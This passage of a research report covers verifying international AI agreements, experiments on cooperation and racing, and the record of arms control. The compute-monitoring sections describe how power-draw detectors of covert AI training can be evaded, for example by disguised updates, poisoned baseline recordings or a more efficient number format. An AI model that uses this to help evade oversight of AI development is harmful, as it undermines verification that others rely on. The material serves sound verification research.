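This would ease the trade-off for trade secrets but not for the location or size of a site. It would not stop a prohibited computation inside the data centre. It would make the results hard to get out, but only if guards also prevented hidden connections. Nobody has built the device yet, and its designers leave the work on the secure facility to others.

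Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore applies most strongly to military and intelligence clusters, whose existence or purpose may be secret. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would adapt the checks to how sensitive each site is for national security. Where no available method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This would reveal little about the work done there, but the state would lose every permitted use of the chips.

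### Counting chips and finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and checking what the known ones do. GPUs are the processors that most AI systems run on.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the memory they need. A register that follows every chip from factory to data centre is still a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and compare a site's expected power use with its actual use.

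For chips already sold, the research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips.

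Satellites can find large data centres. An automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all the smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site can power about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while 100 of these chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the threshold assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

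A cluster of that size could matter. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research achieves as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. If the leader had a million H100s, that share would be 17,000 chips.

Smaller clusters will also become more useful as developers learn to train capable systems with less computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks aimed at AI chips would miss dangerous systems if developers could train them on thousands of scattered consumer devices.

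### Checking what the chips are doing

In 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained AI models, ran finished ones or did other work. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished these three activities with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out because each update of the model's parameters briefly lowers the chip's power draw.

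They then tried to disguise training. The best disguise mixed small updates with ordinary use, and a detector not trained on it caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheater who evaded detection would still need more time.

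Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and taught a detector only what permitted work looks like. The detector raised an alarm in all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recordings of permitted work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal, and the inspectors get no warning. Adding 18 short recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one kind of training completely.

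Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy used per calculation depends on choices the operator controls, such as the number format. An operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. In the worst case, inspectors with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. It falls to 5.9 percent when inspectors can also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions.

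| Task | Achieved so far | Proposed or still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Public information links 78% to an owner | Register of every chip from factory to data centre |
| Find sites | Satellites spot unconcealed sites above about 10 megawatts | Reliable detection of small or concealed sites |
| Identify work | Power sensors recognise training on a single chip | Tests on whole clusters, tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips |
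| Measure work | Measured limits on hidden work for one type of chip | Routine re-running of declared work |
| Check traffic | Detailed design | Working device and secure testing facility |

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

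For chips under inspection, a three-second delay is negligible compared with a window of several months. Hidden sites could take far longer to find, and governments would then have to agree that a finding was a violation and restart their own programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse the response to a violation or who would decide on it. In Gan's example, the agreement ends about four months earlier for each of the first two months lost to these delays.

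## Laboratory experiments on cooperation and races

In most of the models covered so far, restraint and racing are both equilibria under some conditions, and theory alone does not predict which one the players will reach. Laboratory experiments can show what people do in such games, because the experimenter sets the payoffs, the chance of another round and what each player can see.

### The chance of another round

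In a typical experiment, volunteers at computers play a prisoner's dilemma for money against an anonymous partner. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The next table gives its estimates of how many players choose restraint in the first round when the payoffs are equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain restraint if the chance of another round is at least one third.

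| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People new to the game respond only weakly to the chance of another round. Raising that chance from 10.5 to 89.5 percent increases the rate of restraint by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. This explains why experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, in which each person played one game per condition, found only a small effect of repetition.

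Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that could continue after any round with games of a known length that lasted as long on average. Players cooperated more when the end was uncertain, so the length of the game does not fully explain cooperation.

Players seem to cooperate mostly for strategic reasons. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, players could make one choice if the round was the last and another if it was not. They cooperated less often in the last round. In another study, most players said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run. Generosity in other games did not predict cooperation where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

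### The risk of holding back first

The grim trigger condition does not include S, the payoff from holding back when the other player does not. Yet people hold back less often when S is low, because they cannot be sure what their partner will do.

Suppose a player chooses between grim trigger and permanent racing, and thinks the partner will play grim trigger with probability p. Grim trigger is then the better choice if

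p ≥ (1 − δ)(P − S) / ((1 − δ)(P − S) + R − (1 − δ)T − δP).

This is the trust threshold from the assurance game, applied to the whole repeated game. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a 75 percent chance of another round, the threshold is 20 percent. If S falls to −15, the threshold rises to 80 percent, although the grim trigger condition is unchanged. In one experiment with payoffs equivalent to the second case, very few players chose restraint in the first round.

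By the seventh game in the pooled data, 14 percent of players chose restraint in the first round where restraint could not be an equilibrium, and 49 percent did where it could. The difference is slightly larger when the games are split by trust threshold, at 16 percent where the threshold was above one half and 56 percent where it was below.

A trust threshold below one half was often not enough to make restraint common. In one game with an 87.5 percent chance of another round, the threshold was 35 percent, but only about a third of players opened with restraint. In another game with the same chance of continuing, the threshold was 5 percent, and 86 percent of players opened with restraint. The trust thresholds in earlier sections should therefore be read as a matter of degree, with restraint becoming common when it pays even for a player who is very doubtful about the other side.

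Players' doubts were mostly realistic. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partner to do, and the answers were generally accurate. In the pooled data, players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with restraint if their last partner had done so, even though the next partner was usually a different person. A few early encounters can therefore push a group towards restraint or racing.

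### Games with a known end

If both players know which round is the last, the unravelling argument predicts racing from the start. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one. In the new experiment, each participant played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Half the sessions used an easy version, with payoffs equivalent to T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1.8. The others used a hard version, with a higher T and a lower S.

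The share of players who opened with restraint rose to nearly 90 percent in the easy eight-round games, but fell as players gained experience in the hard four-round games.

Longer games appear to help because they offer more rounds of mutual restraint for the same initial risk. Embrey and colleagues used the two remaining conditions to test a common alternative explanation, that people struggle to reason backward through many rounds. They chose payoffs that gave the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game the same trust threshold, about 42 percent. If the difficulty of reasoning backward mattered, players should have shown more restraint in the longer game, but opening restraint was similar in both, mostly between 40 and 60 percent.

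Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. Players learned to hold back until a chosen round and then race. Against someone who starts racing in round five, it is best to start in round four, so racing began earlier as players gained experience. In the easy eight-round games, restraint lasted about six rounds at first and four or five later. After 30 games, restraint in the opening round had still not declined.

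This is roughly what Kreps and colleagues' model of doubt about the other player predicts. It also suggests that a known end date would not immediately ruin an agreement between developers. Developers would not have dozens of earlier races in which to learn to defect sooner, though their advisers could work out the same logic without that experience.

### Errors and unreliable signals

Real rivals can break an agreement by accident or misread what the other side did. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested the effect of accidents in an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review. In most sessions, each player's choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed by the computer. Both players saw the resulting actions but not each other's intended choices.

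At that rate, errors reverse at least one action in 23 percent of rounds. Two players using grim trigger would start a permanent race after about four rounds on average, without either intending it. Yet players held back about as often as the pooled data would predict for games without errors.

They did so by changing strategy. Many waited for two or three bad rounds in a row before retaliating, or returned to restraint after a period of punishment. These patient or forgiving strategies accounted for 47 percent of play without errors and 74 percent with them, while grim trigger fell from 12 to 5 percent.

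In a harder case, each side gets its own unreliable report of what the other did and cannot see the report the other side received. Matsushima and Toyama tested this with payoffs that strongly favoured cooperation. When reports were 90 percent accurate, 78 percent of players opened with restraint, compared with 44 percent when reports were 60 percent accurate. The lower figure is about what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the players met only once.

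These results suggest that inspections can support restraint without being perfect. But the players received a report after every round, and no single round could decide the game. The experiments therefore don't test whether accurate but slow monitoring would work when one side could win before its violation is reported.

### Visible records and uncertain thresholds

In the standard design, a player's record does not follow them to the next partner, so the experiments test repeated play separately from reputation. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) added reputation by having participants alternate between contributing to a common fund and deciding whether to give money to other players, whose past behaviour they could see. Contributions to the fund stayed high while players expected more rounds of giving, but quickly fell towards zero when they expected none. A good record sustained cooperation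 only while other people could still reward it, which matches the models in which customers discipline a developer that still needs their money.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) modeled climate negotiations with an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a shared catastrophe. Groups usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much was enough, even if the damage from failure was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the required amount.

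Uncertainty about the threshold can remove a player's incentive to contribute. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten players 15, and the total needed to prevent it is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of 100 units. Each additional unit within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the contributor and 1.5 to the group. If a unit costs 1, the group gains from it but the contributor loses, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known, a single missing unit can cause the catastrophe, so each player has a reason to contribute if the others do.

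This is a reason for caution about models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies. In practice, developers do not know how capable a system can become before it is dangerous. Two firms that would both stop at a known threshold may keep advancing if they are unsure where it is and each further step seems to add only a little risk.

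### An experiment designed as an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a race directly, using the example payoffs from the start. They recruited volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between a safe option, which moved them forward one step, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

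Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which case they lost all their earnings from the race. Each player's risk of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option.

As in the opening example, the payoffs within a single round form a deadlock, but the accumulated risk can change the game. When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players who are always safe expect to earn much more over the whole race than two who are always unsafe, but not when it is 10 percent.

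#### Predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time in both conditions. They also expected a link between unsafe choices and participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, but found none.

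After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10 percent condition. Its participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, which was significantly more often in a simple comparison. But this group played months later and differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

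#### Copying and falling behind

The best-known results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on.

Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Suppose a participant chose the safe option in that round and would have a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe one now if the rival had also been safe. If the rival was unsafe, the chance rises to about 65 percent in the main regression, but only to about 57 percent in the preregistered one, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. The preregistered estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. The pattern resembles tit for tat, one of the most common strategies in the prisoner's dilemma experiments.

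*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides weaker evidence for this effect than its title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the regression left out each player's opening move. After a participant's own unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of another. In a simpler regression that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

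Unsafe choices put players ahead, so position and past recklessness are hard to separate. A better test would assign some players a lead at random. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations and cannot establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

People who opened with the unsafe option also chose it more often later. This could be because their attitude to the game stayed the same, or because their first move influenced how both players acted afterwards.

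#### A setback that spares the loser

Players in this race risk only their own earnings, whereas a catastrophe in most AI race models harms others too. A player who falls half a step behind and stays there keeps the earnings from each round and can never suffer a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, losing can therefore be safer than winning. In Tan's model of two states, by contrast, the follower suffers the same disaster as the leader, so falling behind offers no protection. The experiment therefore tests whether people will gamble with their own earnings to win a race, but not whether they would endanger everyone.

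### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The share was 56 percent for humans and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

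The next table shows how often players chose the unsafe option at each maximum risk, for the models with published figures. The first row gives the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players copy successful strategies. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
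| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither the humans nor the language models show the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts between 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their version of that model to the human data only by assuming a great deal of random behaviour.

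A model that matches the human average may still be a poor substitute for a group of people, because its play can be much less varied. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. The human participants covered all of them, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with mutual safety.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points between prompts that described the company's executive as least willing to take risks and those that described the executive as most willing. Among humans, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. The models treated the description as an instruction about how to play, so the result is little evidence of how a cautious or bold executive would behave.

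It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but plausible moves alone don't prove it.

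The study therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence about human decision-makers. It would matter more if companies or governments used language models for advice during a race, because the same facts could lead to opposite advice depending on the model and the prompt.

### From volunteers to developers

The experiments differ from an AI race in several ways that matter, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

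The most obvious difference between these experiments and a real race is the stakes. In the AI race experiment at 90 percent risk, two always-safe players could each expect to earn only about £1 more than two always-unsafe ones. People may gamble with £1 for entertainment when they would never gamble with a company or a country. But a government that fears for its survival may be less willing than a volunteer to risk being the only one to hold back. In the repeated-game experiments, a low S (the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects) discouraged restraint even when the future was valuable, which suggests that this second effect could be large.

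Experimental subjects and AI developers also differ in experience. Repetition had strong effects only after people had played several complete games. Developers may face only one race to a decisive AI system, so the closer comparison is the first column of the opening table, where the prospect of future play had little influence. But firms and states have long experience of other repeated dealings and employ people to think through the consequences. No experiment here shows whether that preparation can replace practice at the game itself.

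The volunteers also knew the payoffs, the chance of another round and the risk of a setback, while developers disagree about all of these. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that uncertainty about where the danger begins could make restraint much harder than it was in most of the experiments.

In other respects, developers have more means of cooperating than the volunteers did. Most of the volunteers were strangers who could not talk, sign agreements or inspect each other. Developers can do all three, and they know who their rivals are. Cooperation is therefore harder for anonymous pairs in some ways, but a firm also has to consider its shareholders, employees and several competitors, any of whom can make restraint harder to maintain.

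For these reasons, the percentages should not be applied to AI companies. The direction of some effects is more likely to carry over, especially where it appeared across many payoffs and research teams. If a developer loses less by holding back alone, restraint should become more common, even if this does not change whether restraint can be an equilibrium. The race experiment provides narrower evidence that players copy a rival's unsafe choice, but this finding fits decades of evidence on reciprocity. If developers behave the same way, others across the industry could copy one developer's visible lapse even if none of them has become more willing to take risks.

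## The record of arms control

Arms control is a harder test of restraint between rivals than the laboratory experiments, because governments that agree to limit their weapons risk their security, while the volunteers stood to lose a few pounds.

### How often rivals reach agreement

Arms control agreements are uncommon. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* catalogues about 225 since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. This broad count includes demilitarised zones, agreements between states on fairly good terms, and peace treaties that a winner imposed on a loser, such as the Treaty of Versailles. A count of agreements can't show how often an arms race leads to one, because it omits the races that did not.

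Coe and Vaynman do not provide such a count either. To test their theory that states avoid arms control because of what inspections reveal, they chose three settings that differ widely in period, weapons and kinds of state: the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in these settings are important because they account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they may not be typical.

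For the Cold War, which offered far more possible agreements than the other two settings, Coe and Vaynman paired failed negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964, for example, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their current numbers. The plan required inspections of weapons sites, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked. By 1972 the two sides could count missile silos by satellite, and they signed SALT I. It limited launchers instead of missiles because launchers were visible from space.

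Iraq shows how the same problem can harm an honest party. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both hid the programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

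Some arms control agreements also involve less restraint than the name suggests. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage, often in the same negotiation. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

### Five attempts to limit weapons

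| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | Who cheated | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties (1922, 1930) | Size, guns and total tonnage of large warships | Spies and press reports | Italy and Japan built some cruisers over the weight limit | Japan left at the end of 1936, and the naval race resumed |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspections | Russia, according to the United States | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
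| START and New START (1991, 2010) | Long-range nuclear warheads and launchers | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | No large violation came to light, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 | New START expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union, on a vast scale | Russia admitted it in 1992, and there are still no inspections |
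| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Syria, among others | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |

#### Warships

The naval limits worked without inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one early enough to respond. In this report's terms, the detection lag was short and the response window was long.

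The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had simply tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but found little support for this in the records, as governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive.

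Small violations of the naval limits occurred. The Admiralty knew that spies could miss a little excess tonnage, but thought the excess would make little difference. The treaties ended because Japan no longer wanted them, and it left openly after giving two years' notice. It built the battleship *Yamato* only after leaving, and American intelligence long believed the ship's 18-inch guns were 16-inch ones. Spies could detect a ship more easily than they could measure its capabilities.

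The treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, while competition in other weapons continued.

#### Missiles

The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty sat on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the early 1980s the United States therefore proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, but the Soviet Union refused.

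The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. When Soviet leaders became more willing, American officials realised that the same rules would let Soviet inspectors into American plants with secrets about stealth aircraft and radar. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see a cereal factory. An offer that a state expects to be refused is weak evidence of its intentions.

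The final treaty allowed inspections of listed sites and permanent monitoring of one missile plant on each side. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of a banned one. The second stages differed, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's gate that measured the second stage without opening the canister. Both sides accepted that some violations might escape detection. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

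START and New START left each side with a large arsenal, which made imperfect verification easier to tolerate. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a state that hid 50 more would have increased its force by about 3 percent, while under a total ban the same 50 could have given it a nuclear monopoly.

Detecting a violation does not ensure a response. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the other side expects this reluctance, the threat to resume racing is a weaker deterrent.

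#### Biological and chemical weapons

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

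The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet scientists never believed it had. If so, a real sacrifice failed to build trust because the other side could not observe it. But disbelief was also a convenient excuse for scientists whose careers depended on the Soviet programme.

The discovery did not lead to inspections. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect the secrets of its own biodefence work.

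The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, including of private chemical plants. During the negotiations in 1984, the office of the US defence secretary wanted access to every government-owned site. The State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept. The final treaty lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, though no member has done so. It also includes rules to protect unrelated secrets during these inspections.

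Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American military action and gave up its declared stocks, but international investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

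The contrast between the two treaties suggests that inspections help, but other differences could also explain it. The chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when the great powers had less use for chemical weapons, and large stocks of chemicals are harder to hide than a few vials of bacteria.

### American and Russian nuclear limits up to 2026

In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that some American experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on talks about weapons outside the treaty. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The limits outlasted the inspections by nearly six years. Both sides could still observe silos and submarines by satellite,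 and neither could have built a much larger force quickly.

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. That month, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that by August the two sides were not holding talks on such an agreement.

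China has less reason to accept limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits would permit a huge Chinese build-up, and limits at current levels would keep China permanently behind.

On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In one possible sign of movement, President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries must first make deep cuts.

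The United States and Russia already had inspection procedures that had worked for years, so better verification technology alone would not have saved New START. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that how an agreement would be enforced matters only once both sides are willing to negotiate. The treaty's end also shows how a third competitor can upset an agreement between two. Its limits had suited both countries but became less attractive to Washington as China's arsenal grew.

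### Reassurance at the end of the Cold War

In Kydd's theory of reassurance, a risky step builds trust if a state with hostile intentions would not have taken it. Some Soviet moves in the late 1980s met this condition far better than others.

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing, and the pause lasted 18 months. American officials dismissed it as propaganda because they thought the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. The INF Treaty required a larger sacrifice, since the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But these missiles were a small part of either arsenal.

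In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, and the withdrawal of 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The next year he let the region's communist governments fall. Letting them fall was the strongest signal, because a state that hoped to dominate Western Europe would hardly have given up the territory from which it could attack.

American steps were generally less risky. President Ronald Reagan refused to give up work on missile defence, which Soviet leaders feared. President George H. W. Bush took a bolder step in September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later, although neither side could inspect the other's cuts.

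#### Whether inspections changed beliefs

Inspections came too late to explain the first changes in belief. Soviet leaders began to reconsider their opposition to inspections in the summer of 1986. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, argued that American demands were harmless enough. General Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the general staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country. Openness also helped Gorbachev because it gave him more control over the military.

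In May 1988, two months before the first inspections under the INF Treaty began, Reagan said in Moscow that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Successful inspections did not persuade everyone. When Bush became president in January 1989, his administration paused to review whether Soviet policy had really changed, and its doubts eased mostly after events in Eastern Europe that autumn.

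But the two sides could agree without first resolving their doubts. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty, Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Vaynman thinks such uncertainty made the treaty more likely. A government that is nearly sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement, and one that is nearly sure its rival will comply may not want to pay for inspections. Agreements with strict monitoring should therefore be most likely when governments are unsure, for example when political change in a hostile country makes its intentions harder to judge.

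The payoffs from the start of this report illustrate the argument. Mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. Suppose inspections lower a state's payoff by 0.3 and reveal cheating immediately, so a state whose rival cheats can race in time and get 1 instead of 0. The next table gives a state's expected payoff.

| Chance that the rival complies | No agreement | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
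|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Trust and verification can be complements when trust is low and substitutes when it is high. Inspections are worthwhile only when there is some trust, but complete trust makes them unnecessary.

#### Economic decline and other explanations

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the Soviet retreat largely to economic decline. Scholars in the late 1980s estimated that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 17 percent of its national output on the military. A country under that strain might have cut its forces even if its intentions were still hostile.

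If so, the cuts were weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose Washington thought there was a 30 percent chance that Soviet leaders were benign, and that benign leaders would certainly make the cuts. If hostile leaders had only a 10 percent chance of making them, the cuts should have raised Washington's estimate that the leaders were benign to 81 percent. If economic pressure gave hostile leaders a 60 percent chance of making them, the estimate should have risen only to 42 percent.

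Decline could have reassured the United States in another way, because a rival that can't afford to race is less dangerous whatever it wants. But decline does not fully explain the timing or extent of the retreat. The Soviet economy had been slowing for years before Gorbachev took office, and other Soviet leaders might have responded to the same pressure by holding on to Eastern Europe. The change of leader, the economic crisis and American pressure coincided, so this single case cannot show how much each contributed. At most, it shows that risky steps can accompany a large increase in trust between rivals, even when each has good reason to fear the other.

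### Whether past conduct follows a state

Political scientists disagree about how much states judge one another by their past behaviour. Most studies concern a reputation for resolve, the willingness to fight rather than back down. A reputation for keeping agreements matters more for restraint, but there is less evidence about it.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and argued that leaders attribute behaviour they dislike to another state's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. When an adversary backs down, they assume it had no choice and expect it to stand firm next time. By the same logic, a state might attribute a rival's restraint in AI to a shortage of chips but treat any acceleration as proof of bad intentions, so restraint would build less trust than acceleration destroyed.

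Daryl Press was similarly sceptical in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined how German leaders judged Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, and how American and British leaders judged the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In his account, they asked whether the other side had the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

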